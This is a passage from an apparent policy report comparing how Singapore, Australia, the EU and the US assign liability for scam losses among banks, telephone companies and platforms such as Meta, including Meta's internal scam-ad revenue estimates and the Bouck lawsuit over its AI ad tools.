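Members of parliament have repeatedly asked the government to go further. In February 2026 one asked about unauthorised payments that leave an account within seconds of an alert, according to Mondo Visione's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). Such an alert can satisfy the bank's duty without giving the customer time to react. In September others proposed covering more kinds of scam and adding cryptocurrency platforms. One wanted independent investigators to supplement the banks' own assessments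 of whether they had complied. The minister, Goh Pei Ming, replied that these questions fell outside the bill under debate.

Singapore's scam losses have fallen, but the figures don't show how much the framework contributed. In the first half of 2026, scam cases fell by 14.4% and losses by 17.9% from a year earlier. Phishing cases fell significantly, as expected if the duties worked. But losses to scammers posing as government officials also fell, by 31.7%, and victims of those scams often transfer or hand over the money themselves. The police also disrupted tens of thousands of telephone lines and websites in the same period, which could have reduced both kinds of scam.

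### Orders to Meta and other platforms

Singapore regulates online platforms separately, under the Online Criminal Harms Act 2023. The police can order a platform to remove scam material and can require preventive measures before anyone has lost money. They impose these measures through codes of practice for groups of services and directives to individual companies. Goh (2026), in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, lists the designated services as WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat, Apple, Google, Carousell, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

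The first directive went to Meta on 24 September 2025. In the year to June 2025, the police disrupted about 2,000 fake advertisements and accounts on Facebook using senior officials' images, according to The Star's *Singapore orders Meta to target scammers impersonating government office holders* (2025). Meta had until 30 September to strengthen its facial recognition to catch advertisements using those officials' faces. It also had to remove accounts impersonating them and prioritise reports from users in Singapore, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Whether Meta Complied with Implementation Directive* (2025).

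Scams on Facebook that impersonated the listed officials then decreased, but scammers began impersonating people the directive did not cover. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026) reports both results without figures. In January 2026, the police issued a second directive covering the remaining government office holders and private individuals at high risk of impersonation. It also required Meta to extend facial recognition to well-known Facebook users in Singapore by 30 June.

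This is a clear case of displacement, but the first directive didn't necessarily fail. A fake minister may persuade more people than a fake businessman, so scammers who had to switch may have earned less. The sequence does show a weakness in orders that name the people they protect, because AI tools let scammers replace one face with another very cheaply.

Singapore's anti-scam codes cover more services. The first two took effect in June 2024, and scam cases on online services fell by 37% between 2024 and 2025, according to police figures reported by Singapore Law Watch. Banks and telephone companies adopted new safeguards over the same period, so the codes probably account for only part of the fall. In August 2026 the police issued three stricter codes. Platforms have until 31 January 2027 to comply, according to *Singapore Enhances Safeguards Against Online Scams, Compliance By End-Jan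 2027* (Abu Hassan, 2026). Messaging services will have to make it harder for strangers to contact users, according to AsiaOne's *Combatting scams* (2026). The codes set outcomes without naming particular technologies, so they apply whether or not a scammer used AI.

Until now, a platform that ignored a directive risked a fine of up to S$1 million, plus S$100,000 a day if it continued after conviction. Parliament voted on 9 September 2026 to raise the maximum to S$10 million and to let officials impose penalties without going to court. Goh told parliament that each failure to achieve a required outcome could count separately.

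Even the higher penalty may be small compared with the losses. Meta's Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram were involved in 34.1% of scam cases in the first half of 2026. If their share of losses was similar, victims reached through them lost about S$140 million in those six months. Meta pays none of that directly, and a penalty doesn't compensate the victims. One member of parliament asked whether the government could give the penalty money to victims and let them sue platforms that break the rules, and Goh again said the question was outside the bill.

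### Australia's six duties

Australia put banks, telephone companies and platforms under one law, the Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025, which imposes six kinds of duty. The Australian Treasury's *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* describes draft codes that would turn most of these duties into requirements for each sector.

| Duty | What it involves |
|---|---|
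| Govern | Keep written anti-scam policies, which a senior officer certifies each year |
| Prevent | Banks check customers' identities and act on high-risk payments; platforms verify advertisers and check advertisements before publishing them |
| Detect | Companies monitor for scams; a platform with several services monitors them together |
| Report | Companies send useful information about scams to the competition and consumer regulator, which can pass it on |
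| Disrupt | Banks try to recall payments; platforms act against scam content; telephone companies interrupt scam calls and texts |
| Respond | Companies let people report scams, handle complaints and take part in outside dispute resolution |

Penalties can reach A$50 million per contravention, according to *BVI*, a paper on verifying callers (Pothapala, Singh and colleagues, 2026). A company could owe both a penalty for poor systems and compensation to victims whose losses fall under the framework.

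The Australian government has designated messaging, search and social media services under the law, but the draft rules would cover only services that have at least 200,000 monthly Australian users and belong to a group with worldwide revenue above A$1 billion. Dating apps, online marketplaces, email services and unpaid search results remain outside the law, according to the Consumer Action Law Centre's *Joint Consumer Submission* (2026), made on behalf of 12 organisations. Neither Australia's list nor Singapore's includes voice-cloning services.

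The submission warns that scammers will use these gaps. Members of the group behind it have already seen scammers move from banks to payment apps and remittance companies, which send money abroad. Their casework can't show how much fraud moved, but the pattern resembles the growth in scam payments sent abroad from Britain after it introduced mandatory refunds for domestic transfers.

### One claim against several companies

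The Australian Treasury's *Internal Dispute Resolution under the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) sets out how the government wants companies to handle a scam that passed through several of them. Each company would assess its own compliance and give the victim a statement of the result. The companies would have to cooperate on a joint answer. Those that broke a duty would split the loss equally, though they could agree on different shares in exceptional cases.

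Suppose the retired teacher lived in Australia and lost A$30,000 to a scam advertised on a large social media platform. If the platform failed to verify the advertiser and the receiving bank ignored clear signs of a mule account, each would pay A$15,000. The sending bank would pay nothing if it had met its duties. If all three had failed in their duties, each would pay A$10,000. The teacher would bear the whole loss if none of them had.

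A company could not reduce its share by blaming a business outside the framework, such as a dating app. The Treasury argues that allowing this would leave the victim with part of the loss even though a regulated company had admitted a breach.

The Australian and Singaporean rules divide a loss differently when two companies are at fault. The table shows a phishing loss of $30,000 in local dollars that both frameworks would cover.

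| Who broke a duty | Singapore | Australia, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Bank only | Bank pays $30,000 | Bank pays $30,000 |
| Telephone company only | Telephone company pays $30,000 | Telephone company pays $30,000 |
| Both | Bank pays $30,000 | Each pays $15,000 |
| Neither | Customer bears $30,000 | Customer bears $30,000 |

If the bank has broken a duty, a telephone company in Singapore gains nothing by complying, because the bank pays either way. In the same case, an Australian telephone company would save A$15,000 by complying. If banks nearly always comply, this difference disappears, because a telephone company that breaks a duty then bears the whole loss in both countries.

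Equal shares avoid long arguments about whether a platform was 40% or 60% responsible, but companies can still dispute whether they broke a duty at all, and each has a reason to say that it complied and the others did not. A victim who disagrees with the companies' answer can complain for free to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, the external dispute body. Rules published in March 2026 extended its role to banks that receive scam money, according to HWL Ebsworth's *AFCA's New Rules and the Scams Prevention Framework*. The law also allows victims to sue for damages.

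The Treasury proposes an exception for small losses. Companies should automatically refund verified losses below A$3,000, because investigating one could cost more than the refund. If three regulated companies were involved in a scam that took A$2,400, each might pay A$800. The exception would appear in ministerial guidance, which companies must take into account when they handle complaints.

Under the exception, someone who loses A$2,900 would get it all back, but someone who loses A$3,100 might have to show a breach. Companies would also have to pay regardless of fault for small scams, which British payment firms say they can hardly detect, while large and more suspicious payments would stay under the fault-based rule. Lower investigation costs may justify this, but the exception is unlikely to do much to make banks prevent scams.

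### When the Australian rules take effect

The Federal Register of Legislation's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—Regulated Sectors) Designation 2026* (2026) brought the three sectors under the law. The government registered it on 28 May 2026, more than a year after parliament passed the Act. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, reports that companies had to join the outside dispute scheme from 1 September. The government's announcement, *Albanese Government steps up industry protections to stop scams* (2026), gives 31 March 2027 as the date when the sectors must take stronger action against scams. The duty to send scam information to the regulator depends on further rules, which the government intends to have in effect by the end of 2027.

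The *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework) Rules 2026* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026), registered on 31 August, define the thresholds for platforms and exempt certain services, but they contain no part on complaints or on dividing liability. They therefore do not give legal effect to the equal split or the A$3,000 refunds.

### Duties or automatic refunds

Supporters of the Australian approach say the priority should be to stop scams before anyone loses money. The Australian Banking Association's *ABA statement on Scam Prevention Framework* (2026) calls for clear duties across all three sectors and for consumers to keep taking sensible precautions. Banks also worry that generous refunds would attract scammers. The responsible minister, Daniel Mulino, similarly told the broadcaster ABC that the wrong incentives could make Australia a "soft target", according to The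 Daily Aus' *Verified scam victims could automatically get up to $3,000*.

The British evidence so far gives little support to that worry. A scammer keeps the same money whether or not the victim later gets a refund, so refunds help scammers mainly if they make customers less careful or encourage false claims. Little sign of either appeared in the first year of Britain's refund duty, and losses fell.

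The supporters' stronger argument is that duties can reach companies that Britain's refund rule leaves out. A platform has to verify advertisers even if no victim complains, and a regulator can act on a pattern of failures that no single victim could see. Australia's securities regulator won an A$35 million penalty from a bank for poor scam prevention before the new duties began, according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia's world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation* (2026).

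Consumer groups support duties for all three sectors but think the drafts would require victims to prove too much. Their joint submission describes a couple in their 80s who let scammers install software on their computer. The scammers took about A$100,000 through more than 100 transactions in 48 hours. The couple's bank did not intervene until a receiving bank raised the alarm, and recovered A$11.20. The complaints authority still found in favour of the couple's bank.

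The authority decided that case without a law specific to scams, so the new duties might produce a different result. But the couple would still need to know which alerts the bank's systems had raised and what staff did about them, and only the bank has those records. The groups want companies to hand over such evidence with every statement of compliance. They fear that a company could otherwise say it took "reasonable steps" and leave the victim unable to challenge that claim.

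They also want companies to pay the victim first and settle their shares afterwards, and they want automatic refunds for losses up to A$10,000. Paying first is sensible, because a dispute between a bank and a platform over their shares is no reason to delay the victim's money. But it would not help victims when every company involved denies a breach. The higher limit would help more of those people, but it would move the system closer to Britain's.

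The choice between precise and general duties is harder. A victim can prove a breach of Singapore's 12-hour wait with a few timestamps. But scammers can read the guidelines and wait 12 hours, and a bank gains nothing under the framework by adding a safeguard that isn't on the list. The Australian groups acknowledge part of this problem. They want firm limits on bulk texts but suggest keeping some of them secret so that scammers can't stay just below them.

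General duties such as "proportionate action" can adapt to new scams, but companies and victims may not know what these duties require until courts or the complaints authority have decided many cases. The authority can currently consider what is fair in all the circumstances, while the Treasury wants it to judge companies mainly by whether they complied with the codes. That would make outcomes more predictable, but a weak code would lead to weak prevention, because a bank or platform that followed it would seldom have to pay for the remaining scams.

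### Losses before the duties begin

Australians lost A$2.18 billion to scams in 2025, 7.8% more than in 2024, according to National Anti-Scam Centre figures cited by Pothapala and colleagues. Of 481,523 reports, 274,577 involved a loss, which implies an average loss of about A$7,900, but the median was A$400. The proposed automatic refunds would therefore help most people who lose money but cover only a small part of the total loss.

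Australia's main duties are too new for their effects to have been measured. Without the new duties, losses fell from a peak of A$3.1 billion in 2022 to about 30% below that in 2025, although they had begun rising again before the end of 2025. Changes that would have happened anyway could therefore look like effects of the framework in a simple comparison of losses before and after March 2027.

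## How EU law lets banks recover refunds from online platforms

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation will soon require a bank to refund most consumers who send money to a scammer posing as that bank, even if the bank's controls were good. If the scam began with an advertisement or website that an online platform knew was fraudulent and left up, the bank can recover the refund from the platform. However, the retired teacher who believed a fake investment advertisement would usually get no refund, so the teacher's bank would have nothing to recover.

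The regulation is not yet law. The Council, which represents the 27 member governments, adopted the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026), which cites the Council's voting results. The European Parliament's economic committee approved it on 1 December, and Parliament has listed the final vote for 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Defeat seems unlikely, since the committee backed the underlying deal by 50 votes to 2 in May, as Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports.

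The agreed text appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The regulation enters into force 20 days after publication, and most of its rules apply 21 months later. If the EU publishes it in January 2027, banks could start using the new right against platforms in autumn 2028.

### Which scam victims get a refund

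The new refund right covers consumers who authorise a payment because a scammer pretends to be their own bank or other payment firm. The scammer must also use a channel that appears to belong to that firm, such as a telephone number, email address, app or website, including a copy of the firm's real website.

The customer has to tell the bank promptly and report the scam to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to refund the full amount or explain why it refuses. It may refuse only if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect the customer of fraud or gross negligence, and it has to prove either one in a dispute. Before concluding either, it must ask the customer what happened, and it cannot treat silence as an admission.

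Gross negligence means a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping a PIN next to the card where a thief can easily find it. Relevant factors include how new and complex the scam was, whether the customer had fallen for the same kind before, and whether the bank gave a specific warning. A convincing clone of a bank adviser's voice should therefore count in the customer's favour.

For these victims the EU rule is more generous than Britain's, because it has no £85,000 cap. But it covers only one type of scam. The Portugal Brief notes that it excludes payments to someone posing as a relative, a police officer, a courier or an investment adviser. Portuguese police warned in November that takeovers of WhatsApp accounts, which scammers use to ask a victim's family for money, had nearly tripled since September. Even some bank impersonation may fall outside the rule, because a caller who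 claims to work for the bank but rings from an unfamiliar mobile number is not clearly using one of the bank's channels.

The negotiators rejected a general refund right because they thought it would cost payment firms too much and might make customers less careful. So far, the British evidence gives little support to the worry about carelessness.

Victims of other scams have one more route to a refund. Both the sending and the receiving firm must monitor payments for signs of fraud, and the sending firm must refund the customer if it can't show that both did so. This could help the retired teacher if a bank had skipped the check. But the firms only have to monitor payments, not catch every scam, so a bank whose system checked the payment and let it through would probably owe nothing. In that respect the rule resembles the American chip card shift.

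### Refund first, or investigate first?

In October 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in Case C-70/25 on the Polish woman who lost about €700 through a fake bank website after a supposed buyer on an online marketplace sent her the link. The court held that her bank had to refund her first and could argue gross negligence later, because customers would otherwise have to sue for money that the bank should have returned immediately.

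The ruling interprets the current directive, and the new regulation will weaken the ruling's effect. A bank with objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence will be able to investigate for up to 15 business days before deciding whether to refund an unauthorised payment. Under that rule, the Polish bank might have kept the €700 for three weeks and then refused to pay, leaving the customer to complain or sue. The bank would still have to prove gross negligence, but many people would probably not pursue a claim for €700.

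### What a bank must show to recover the money

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, protects hosting services, such as social networks, marketplaces and companies that host websites, from liability for material they store for their users. The protection applies while a service does not know that the material is illegal and, in a claim for damages, is not aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has that knowledge or awareness, it keeps the protection only if it quickly removes or blocks the material. American platforms have broader protection, because Section 230 generally applies even after someone has told them about the material.

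The new recourse clause, Article 78(1a) in the agreed text, applies when a hosting service of any size fails to meet these conditions. The service must then compensate the bank for refunds that resulted from the illegal content. A bank would need to establish the following.

| What the bank must show | Likely evidence |
|---|---|
| It owed a refund for an unauthorised payment or for impersonation of the bank | The customer's account, the police report and payment records |
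| The service hosted illegal content | A copy of the advertisement or fake website |
| The service knew about the content, or about facts that made its illegality apparent | A dated report to the service |
| The service did not remove or block it quickly | Evidence that it was still online later |
| The content led to the payment | The link the customer followed and the platform's records |

The clause doesn't require a report, though a report is the easiest way to prove knowledge. In a 2011 case about eBay, the Court of Justice held that a service can also become aware of illegal content through its own investigations. It added that a vague or poorly supported report may not be enough. The test is whether a diligent business should have recognised the illegality from what it knew. A report from the bank that the linked website is not its own is therefore stronger than a report that just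 calls the content a scam.

The last item in the table may be the hardest to prove. A customer may not remember which advertisement came first, and the platform holds the records of who clicked on it. The regulation puts the burden of proof on payment firms in several kinds of dispute, but the recourse clause doesn't assign it. National courts will have to decide how much the bank must prove and whether the platform must show that it met the conditions for protection.

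The clause lets the bank recover "any losses incurred or sums paid" under the two refund rules. This clearly includes the refund and may include the bank's investigation costs, although the explanatory text mentions only the amount refunded. The clause has no formula for dividing a loss when the bank was careless too.

Platforms may argue that the recourse clause isn't enough on its own to make them pay, and that a bank must first prove a breach of national law. Losing the protection of the Digital Services Act only removes a defence, so the grounds for liability must come from another law. The recourse clause seems to provide them, since it orders the platform to compensate the bank. But one explanatory paragraph refers to hosting services that fail the conditions *and* become liable, and another leaves banks' claims against other companies to national law. The bank has the better argument,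 because explanatory paragraphs can't override an article, but the courts will probably have to settle the point in an early case.

### An advertisement reported on Monday

Suppose an advertisement on a social media platform carries a bank's name and logo and links to a copy of its website. On Monday a bank employee reports it through the platform's reporting tool, identifying the advertisement and explaining that the website is fake. The platform does nothing. On Thursday a customer clicks on the advertisement. The fake website warns that criminals have accessed the customer's account and gives details of a "safe account", to which the customer transfers €8,000. On Friday the customer realises what happened and tells the bank and the police.

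The bank has to refund the €8,000 because the scammer used a copy of its website. The bank can then claim the money from the platform, which had a precise report but left the advertisement up for three days. Neither law sets a number of days for removal, so the platform could argue that it acted quickly enough, though this would be hard to argue about an obvious copy of a bank's website.

Now suppose that no one had reported the advertisement. The bank still owes the customer €8,000, but it can recover the money only by showing that the platform knew in some other way, for example because its own staff had flagged the advertisement. The Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to monitor everything their users post, and the new regulation doesn't change that.

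The result changes again if the reported advertisement shows a synthetic video of a famous investor and the customer sends €8,000 to a fake trading scheme. The platform still ignored a report, as in the original case, but the bank normally owes no refund because nobody impersonated it and the customer authorised the payment.

| Advertisement | Customer bears | Bank bears | Platform bears |
|---|---|---|---|
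| Copy of the bank, reported on Monday | €0 | €0 | €8,000 |
| Copy of the bank, platform unaware | €0 | €8,000 | €0 |
| Fake investor, reported on Monday | €8,000 | €0 | €0 |

The customer in the last row could still sue the platform under the Digital Services Act or national law, but without a bank's lawyers and records. If the bank owed a refund because it had failed to monitor the payment, it couldn't use the recourse clause against the platform, because the clause covers refunds for unauthorised payments and bank impersonation but not for missing checks. Member states may also introduce more generous refund rights, but it is doubtful that the clause would let banks recover the extra refunds.

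### How platforms are likely to respond

When fraudulent online content leads to payment fraud, banks will have to report it to the hosting service without undue delay. They can apply to become "trusted flaggers", whose reports platforms must handle first. Banks will also have to share information about suspected fraud with each other, including their reports to platforms. One bank's report could therefore help another prove what a platform knew. This could make the clause more useful when a large campaign targets customers of several banks, because one good report may be enough.

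These rules give platforms a strong reason to act on reports, but much less reason to stop scams before anyone reports them. Suppose an advertisement costs banks €10,000 a day in refunds and runs for four days before the first report. If the platform then removes it at once, the banks bear €40,000 and the platform pays nothing. If the platform leaves it up for six more days, it could have to pay most of the additional €60,000. Blocking the advertisement before it ran would save the banks €40,000, but would not save any compensation for a platform that would have removed it as soon as it was reported.

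AI makes this weakness more serious. After a platform removes a scam advertisement, the scammer can upload a new version the next day with a different face, script and web address. A report about the old version doesn't necessarily make the platform aware of the new one, so the banks may pay for the first victims of each version. Scammers in Singapore adapted in a similar way after the first police directive to Meta.

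The clause could also lead cautious platforms to remove legitimate advertisements after weak or malicious reports. A platform that leaves a scam up may have to refund a bank, while one that removes an honest advertisement usually loses only the advertising fee.

Good evidence on these effects will take years to emerge. Payment firms will have to tell regulators the value of the fraud they refunded and refused to refund, and why they refused, and EU authorities will publish the totals annually. The reporting requirements don't include money recovered from platforms. The Commission must review the recourse clause five years after the regulation enters into force, which would be early 2032 if the EU publishes the regulation in January 2027.

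### Checks on advertisers, and duties for telephone companies

A separate rule addresses the fake investment advertisements that the refund right leaves out. Very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must ask anyone advertising a regulated financial service for an authorisation or registration number, or other information showing that the advertiser is authorised or acts for an authorised firm. If the advertiser does not provide this, they must refuse the advertisement. The rule covers banking, credit, insurance, pensions, payments and investments, including cryptocurrency services.

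The platform must also make its best efforts to check the information before the advertisement runs, for example against official registers, if automated tools can do this at reasonable cost. These checks should stop the least careful scammers. Others could copy a real firm's number or take over an authorised company's advertising account. They could also advertise a "free trading course" or a fake news story about a celebrity's fortune, and mention the investment only after the victim has clicked. A platform that looks only at an advertisement's declared purpose would miss these advertisements. The regulation makes advertisers alone responsible for the accuracy of the information they supply.

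A platform that skips these checks doesn't automatically owe a bank anything. The European Commission would enforce the duty to run them, according to the law firm Freshfields' overview *PSD3/PSR* (2026). If the teacher lost €30,000 because a platform never asked a scammer for an authorisation number, the platform might pay a fine, but the recourse clause would not make it pay for the loss.

The recourse clause doesn't cover telephone companies, but they must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to detect and prevent impersonation fraud, including calls that display a false number. Email and messaging services have the same duty. None of these companies may comply by monitoring communications indiscriminately. They must also set up channels for exchanging information with payment firms, or join an existing system, and warn their users about new scams.

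So if a scammer displays the bank's real number and uses a cloned voice to persuade a customer to transfer €8,000, the bank refunds the customer, and any claim it has against the telephone company must be based on national law. If there were no suitable claim under that law, the bank would be in the same position as Michigan First, the American credit union that sued T-Mobile.

### A win for Parliament, or a narrow exception?

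René Repasi, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the regulation, called the agreement "a win for the Parliament" because it made platforms liable for fraud that started on their services, according to Parliament's *Payment services deal*. He added that platforms would have to reimburse banks "in certain cases".

Lawyers have described the same result more cautiously. Freshfields writes that the negotiators discussed specific liability rules for large technology companies but adopted only the right of recourse against hosting services. According to an earlier commentary published by Mondaq, the Council's negotiating position had "significantly reduced" the obligations Parliament wanted to place on platforms and telecommunications companies.

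These accounts differ mainly in what they compare the clause with. The clause is a real change, because EU payment law previously gave banks no specific right to recover refunds from a platform, but it is much narrower than a general duty to pay for scams. Repasi's description is fair for a fake bank website that someone has reported. The lawyers' reading is more accurate for fake investment schemes, because the customer usually has no right to a refund and the platform therefore has nothing to reimburse.

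### The Commission's case against Meta

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026). The finding is preliminary, and Meta can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. Fines under the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

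The Commission can act against inadequate systems without tracing any particular victim's loss. Its case is therefore a useful addition to the recourse clause, which gives platforms very little reason to screen advertisements in advance. A large fine could give them a stronger reason, and could also address investment scams for which no bank owes a refund.

Even a final decision against Meta would not prove a bank's claim over a particular advertisement. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the Court of Justice held that a platform must know about specific illegal content to lose its protection, and that knowing in general that users post illegal material is not enough. Meta's internal documents, which have become evidence in American lawsuits, may show how much the company knew about scam advertising overall, but a European bank would still need to show what Meta knew about the advertisement that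 deceived the bank's customer.

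## Meta's scam advertisements and the American lawsuits

Meta does not have to refund Americans who lose money to scam advertisements on its platforms. In internal documents, its staff compared the revenue from these advertisements with the fines regulators might impose. Victims have sued, and their most successful argument so far is that Meta's AI tools helped to write the advertisements. In March 2026 a federal judge held that Meta could lose the protection of Section 230 on this ground, but in June the same judge dismissed the case under securities law.

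### Scam revenue and expected fines

In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams, illegal casinos, banned medical products and other banned goods. It also estimated that each day it showed users 15 billion scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud, which brought in about $7 billion a year. Reuters reported these internal estimates in November and December 2025, in articles that the Pulitzer Prizes republished as *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

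Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective and distorted view of its work against fraud. He also disputed several specific points.

| What Reuters reported from the documents | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| About 10% of 2024 revenue came from scams and banned goods | The estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements; the true share was lower, but Meta gave no new figure |
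| Suspected scammers paid higher prices | The aim was to reduce scam advertising, and tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue |
| In early 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |
| Managers decided to act only when regulators were about to force them | This is not company policy |

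Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated the chance of fraud at 95% or more. A company that had to pay for the resulting losses would probably choose a much lower threshold. Suppose an advertiser would bring a platform $1,000 in profit but, if fraudulent, would take $5,000 from users. A platform that had to refund those users would gain by refusing the advertiser once the chance of fraud passed 20%. It would also turn away many honest advertisers, just as merchants that pay for chargebacks turn away many honest customers. A platform that doesn't have to refund users loses $1,000 by refusing the advertiser, unless scams hurt it in some other way.

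Under a policy introduced in 2024, Meta charges suspected scammers more to win its advertising auctions when it is less than 95% certain that they are committing fraud. Meta keeps the extra money, and the victims get none of it. The higher price should deter scammers with small profits, but one who expects to take $5,000 from users can easily afford to pay $1,500 for space worth $1,000.

The 0.15% limit came to about $135 million in the first half of 2025, when Meta's total revenue was $90 billion. If scams and banned goods still made up 10% of revenue, the team could give up only about 1.5% of the revenue from them, and honest advertisements blocked by mistake counted towards the limit. Yet Meta planned to reduce the 10.1% share to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a much bigger cut. The limit and the planned cut are compatible if Meta expected honest advertisers to buy most of the freed advertising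 space, or if the limit was as loose as Stone says.

Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. According to a November 2024 document, scam advertisements with higher legal risk, such as those impersonating a brand or public figure, earned Meta $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any settlement with regulators would cost. The $3.5 billion is revenue, not profit, and a company deciding how much to spend on prevention should compare the cost of each measure with the fines that measure would avoid. But if the fine stays at $1 billion however much victims lose, Meta has little reason to prevent additional scams.

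Another internal analysis estimated that rules making Meta liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost the company up to $9.3 billion, though Reuters did not report the assumptions behind that figure. Meta's staff thought that paying for losses could cost several times as much as the fines they expected.

### When Meta chose to act

Meta has acted faster against scams that threatened its own business. In 2022 it told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because these scams could upset advertisers and public figures. Ordinary users got less help. In 2023 safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96%.

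Meta's work in China suggests that it could have prevented much more fraud. Chinese companies bought more than $18 billion of advertising from Meta in 2024, and Meta calculated that 19% of this money came from scams and other banned content. In the second half of the year, a special team cut the share to 9%. Then, after what one document calls "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive), Meta paused the team's work and later disbanded the team. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

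Stone said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Reuters could not find out exactly what Zuckerberg did. Whatever the reason, ten percentage points of $18 billion is $1.8 billion a year, which is a lot to give up when someone else bears the losses from the scams.

### Section 230 and promises to users

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It covers paid advertisements as well as ordinary posts. Someone who loses money to a scam advertisement therefore has to base any claim against the platform on what the platform itself said or did.

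One approach is to argue that Meta broke a promise to remove scams. The claim then concerns Meta's promise rather than the scammer's advertisement. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 does not bar such contract claims.

Users must still show that Meta made a binding promise. In papers filed with the Ninth Circuit in September 2026, Meta argued that its terms do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content away from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). Meta says its statement about taking "appropriate action" against harmful content is only a warning that it may remove what users post. The Facebook users who brought the case reply that Meta can keep scammers off the platform, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026). Even if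 it can, a contract claim depends on what Meta agreed to do.

Even if the users win, the lawsuits might do little to prevent scams, because a platform that has to pay for breaking promises in its terms of service can rewrite them to promise less.

### The advertisements with a Bank of America executive

The other approach is to argue that the platform helped to create the advertisement. Section 230 protects a service only from liability for information supplied by *another* "information content provider". The statute defines that term to include anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a scammer and a platform can both be providers of the same advertisement. Under a 2008 Ninth Circuit decision, a platform loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal.

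Joshua Bouck and other investors used this argument against Meta in the federal court for northern California. They had seen advertisements in which well-known figures seemed to promote free investment groups. One showed Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, apparently offering share tips with daily returns of 30% to 40%. She had no connection with the group.

The advertisements led to WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers recommended shares in a small Chinese company, China Liberal Education Holdings. The share price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in eight days in January 2025, while the scammers' partners sold from a secret holding of 240 million shares. When the holding became public on 30 January, the price fell to 15 cents. The investors say they lost more than $300 million.

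According to the complaint, the scammers used three of Meta's advertising tools. Flexible Format chooses the layout and images for each user. Dynamic Creative mixes images, text and other material into new combinations. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to produce new text and images. There were at least 86 versions of the advertisements featuring Subramanian, according to the complaint.

In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He reasoned that if Meta's tools wrote some of the false statements, Meta itself created those statements, even though the scammers supplied the idea. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) includes long extracts from the ruling.

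The judge cited a test by the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz, who bought advertisements asking people if they wanted to earn 10% a week. Meta's AI tool offered ten alternatives, including one that promised "steady weekly income with our proven system". Horwitz had not written that claim and did not use it. The test is good evidence of what the tool could do in late 2025, but it doesn't show which words the tool wrote for the scammers in the Bouck case.

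### What does an automated review system know?

The investors had to get past Section 230 and also allege that Meta had done something unlawful. Seeborg let them proceed with claims that Meta had aided fraud, been negligent and unjustly enriched itself. He rejected their contract claim because Meta's terms restrict what users may post but do not commit Meta to enforcing those restrictions.

Under California law, aiding a fraud requires knowledge of the particular fraud. General knowledge that scams are common is not enough, as is also the case under the EU's rules for platforms. Seeborg thought Meta might have gained the required knowledge when it reviewed the advertisements, because their promises were so absurd. Meta replied that it relied heavily on software for the review, but this did not persuade the judge, because Meta had chosen to use the software.

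Two law professors criticised this reasoning. In *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, Tushnet (2026) argues that it effectively treats general knowledge of scams as specific knowledge, and penalises a company for using automated review rather than no review. She also asks how victims could reasonably have relied on advertisements that the judge called ridiculous. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman (2026) thinks the question of when a machine "knows" something deserves more careful treatment.

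Tushnet's point about review matters for prevention because a platform may prefer not to check advertisements if what it learns by checking makes it liable. Britain's refund duty avoids this problem, because payment firms owe the money whether or not they checked the payment.

In his March ruling, Seeborg assumed that the facts in the complaint were true and asked whether they would support a claim. He did not find that Meta had done anything wrong. The *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), from the American law firm Katten, stresses that the ruling made no findings of fact and does not bind other courts. To win, the investors would have had to prove that the scammers used Meta's tools and that the tools contributed to the deception.

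### Why the case then failed

On 11 June, Seeborg dismissed the case before they had a chance to prove it. He relied on the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which bars large class actions under state law over false statements connected with buying or selling nationally traded securities. Congress passed it to stop investors from avoiding the stricter requirements for federal securities suits.

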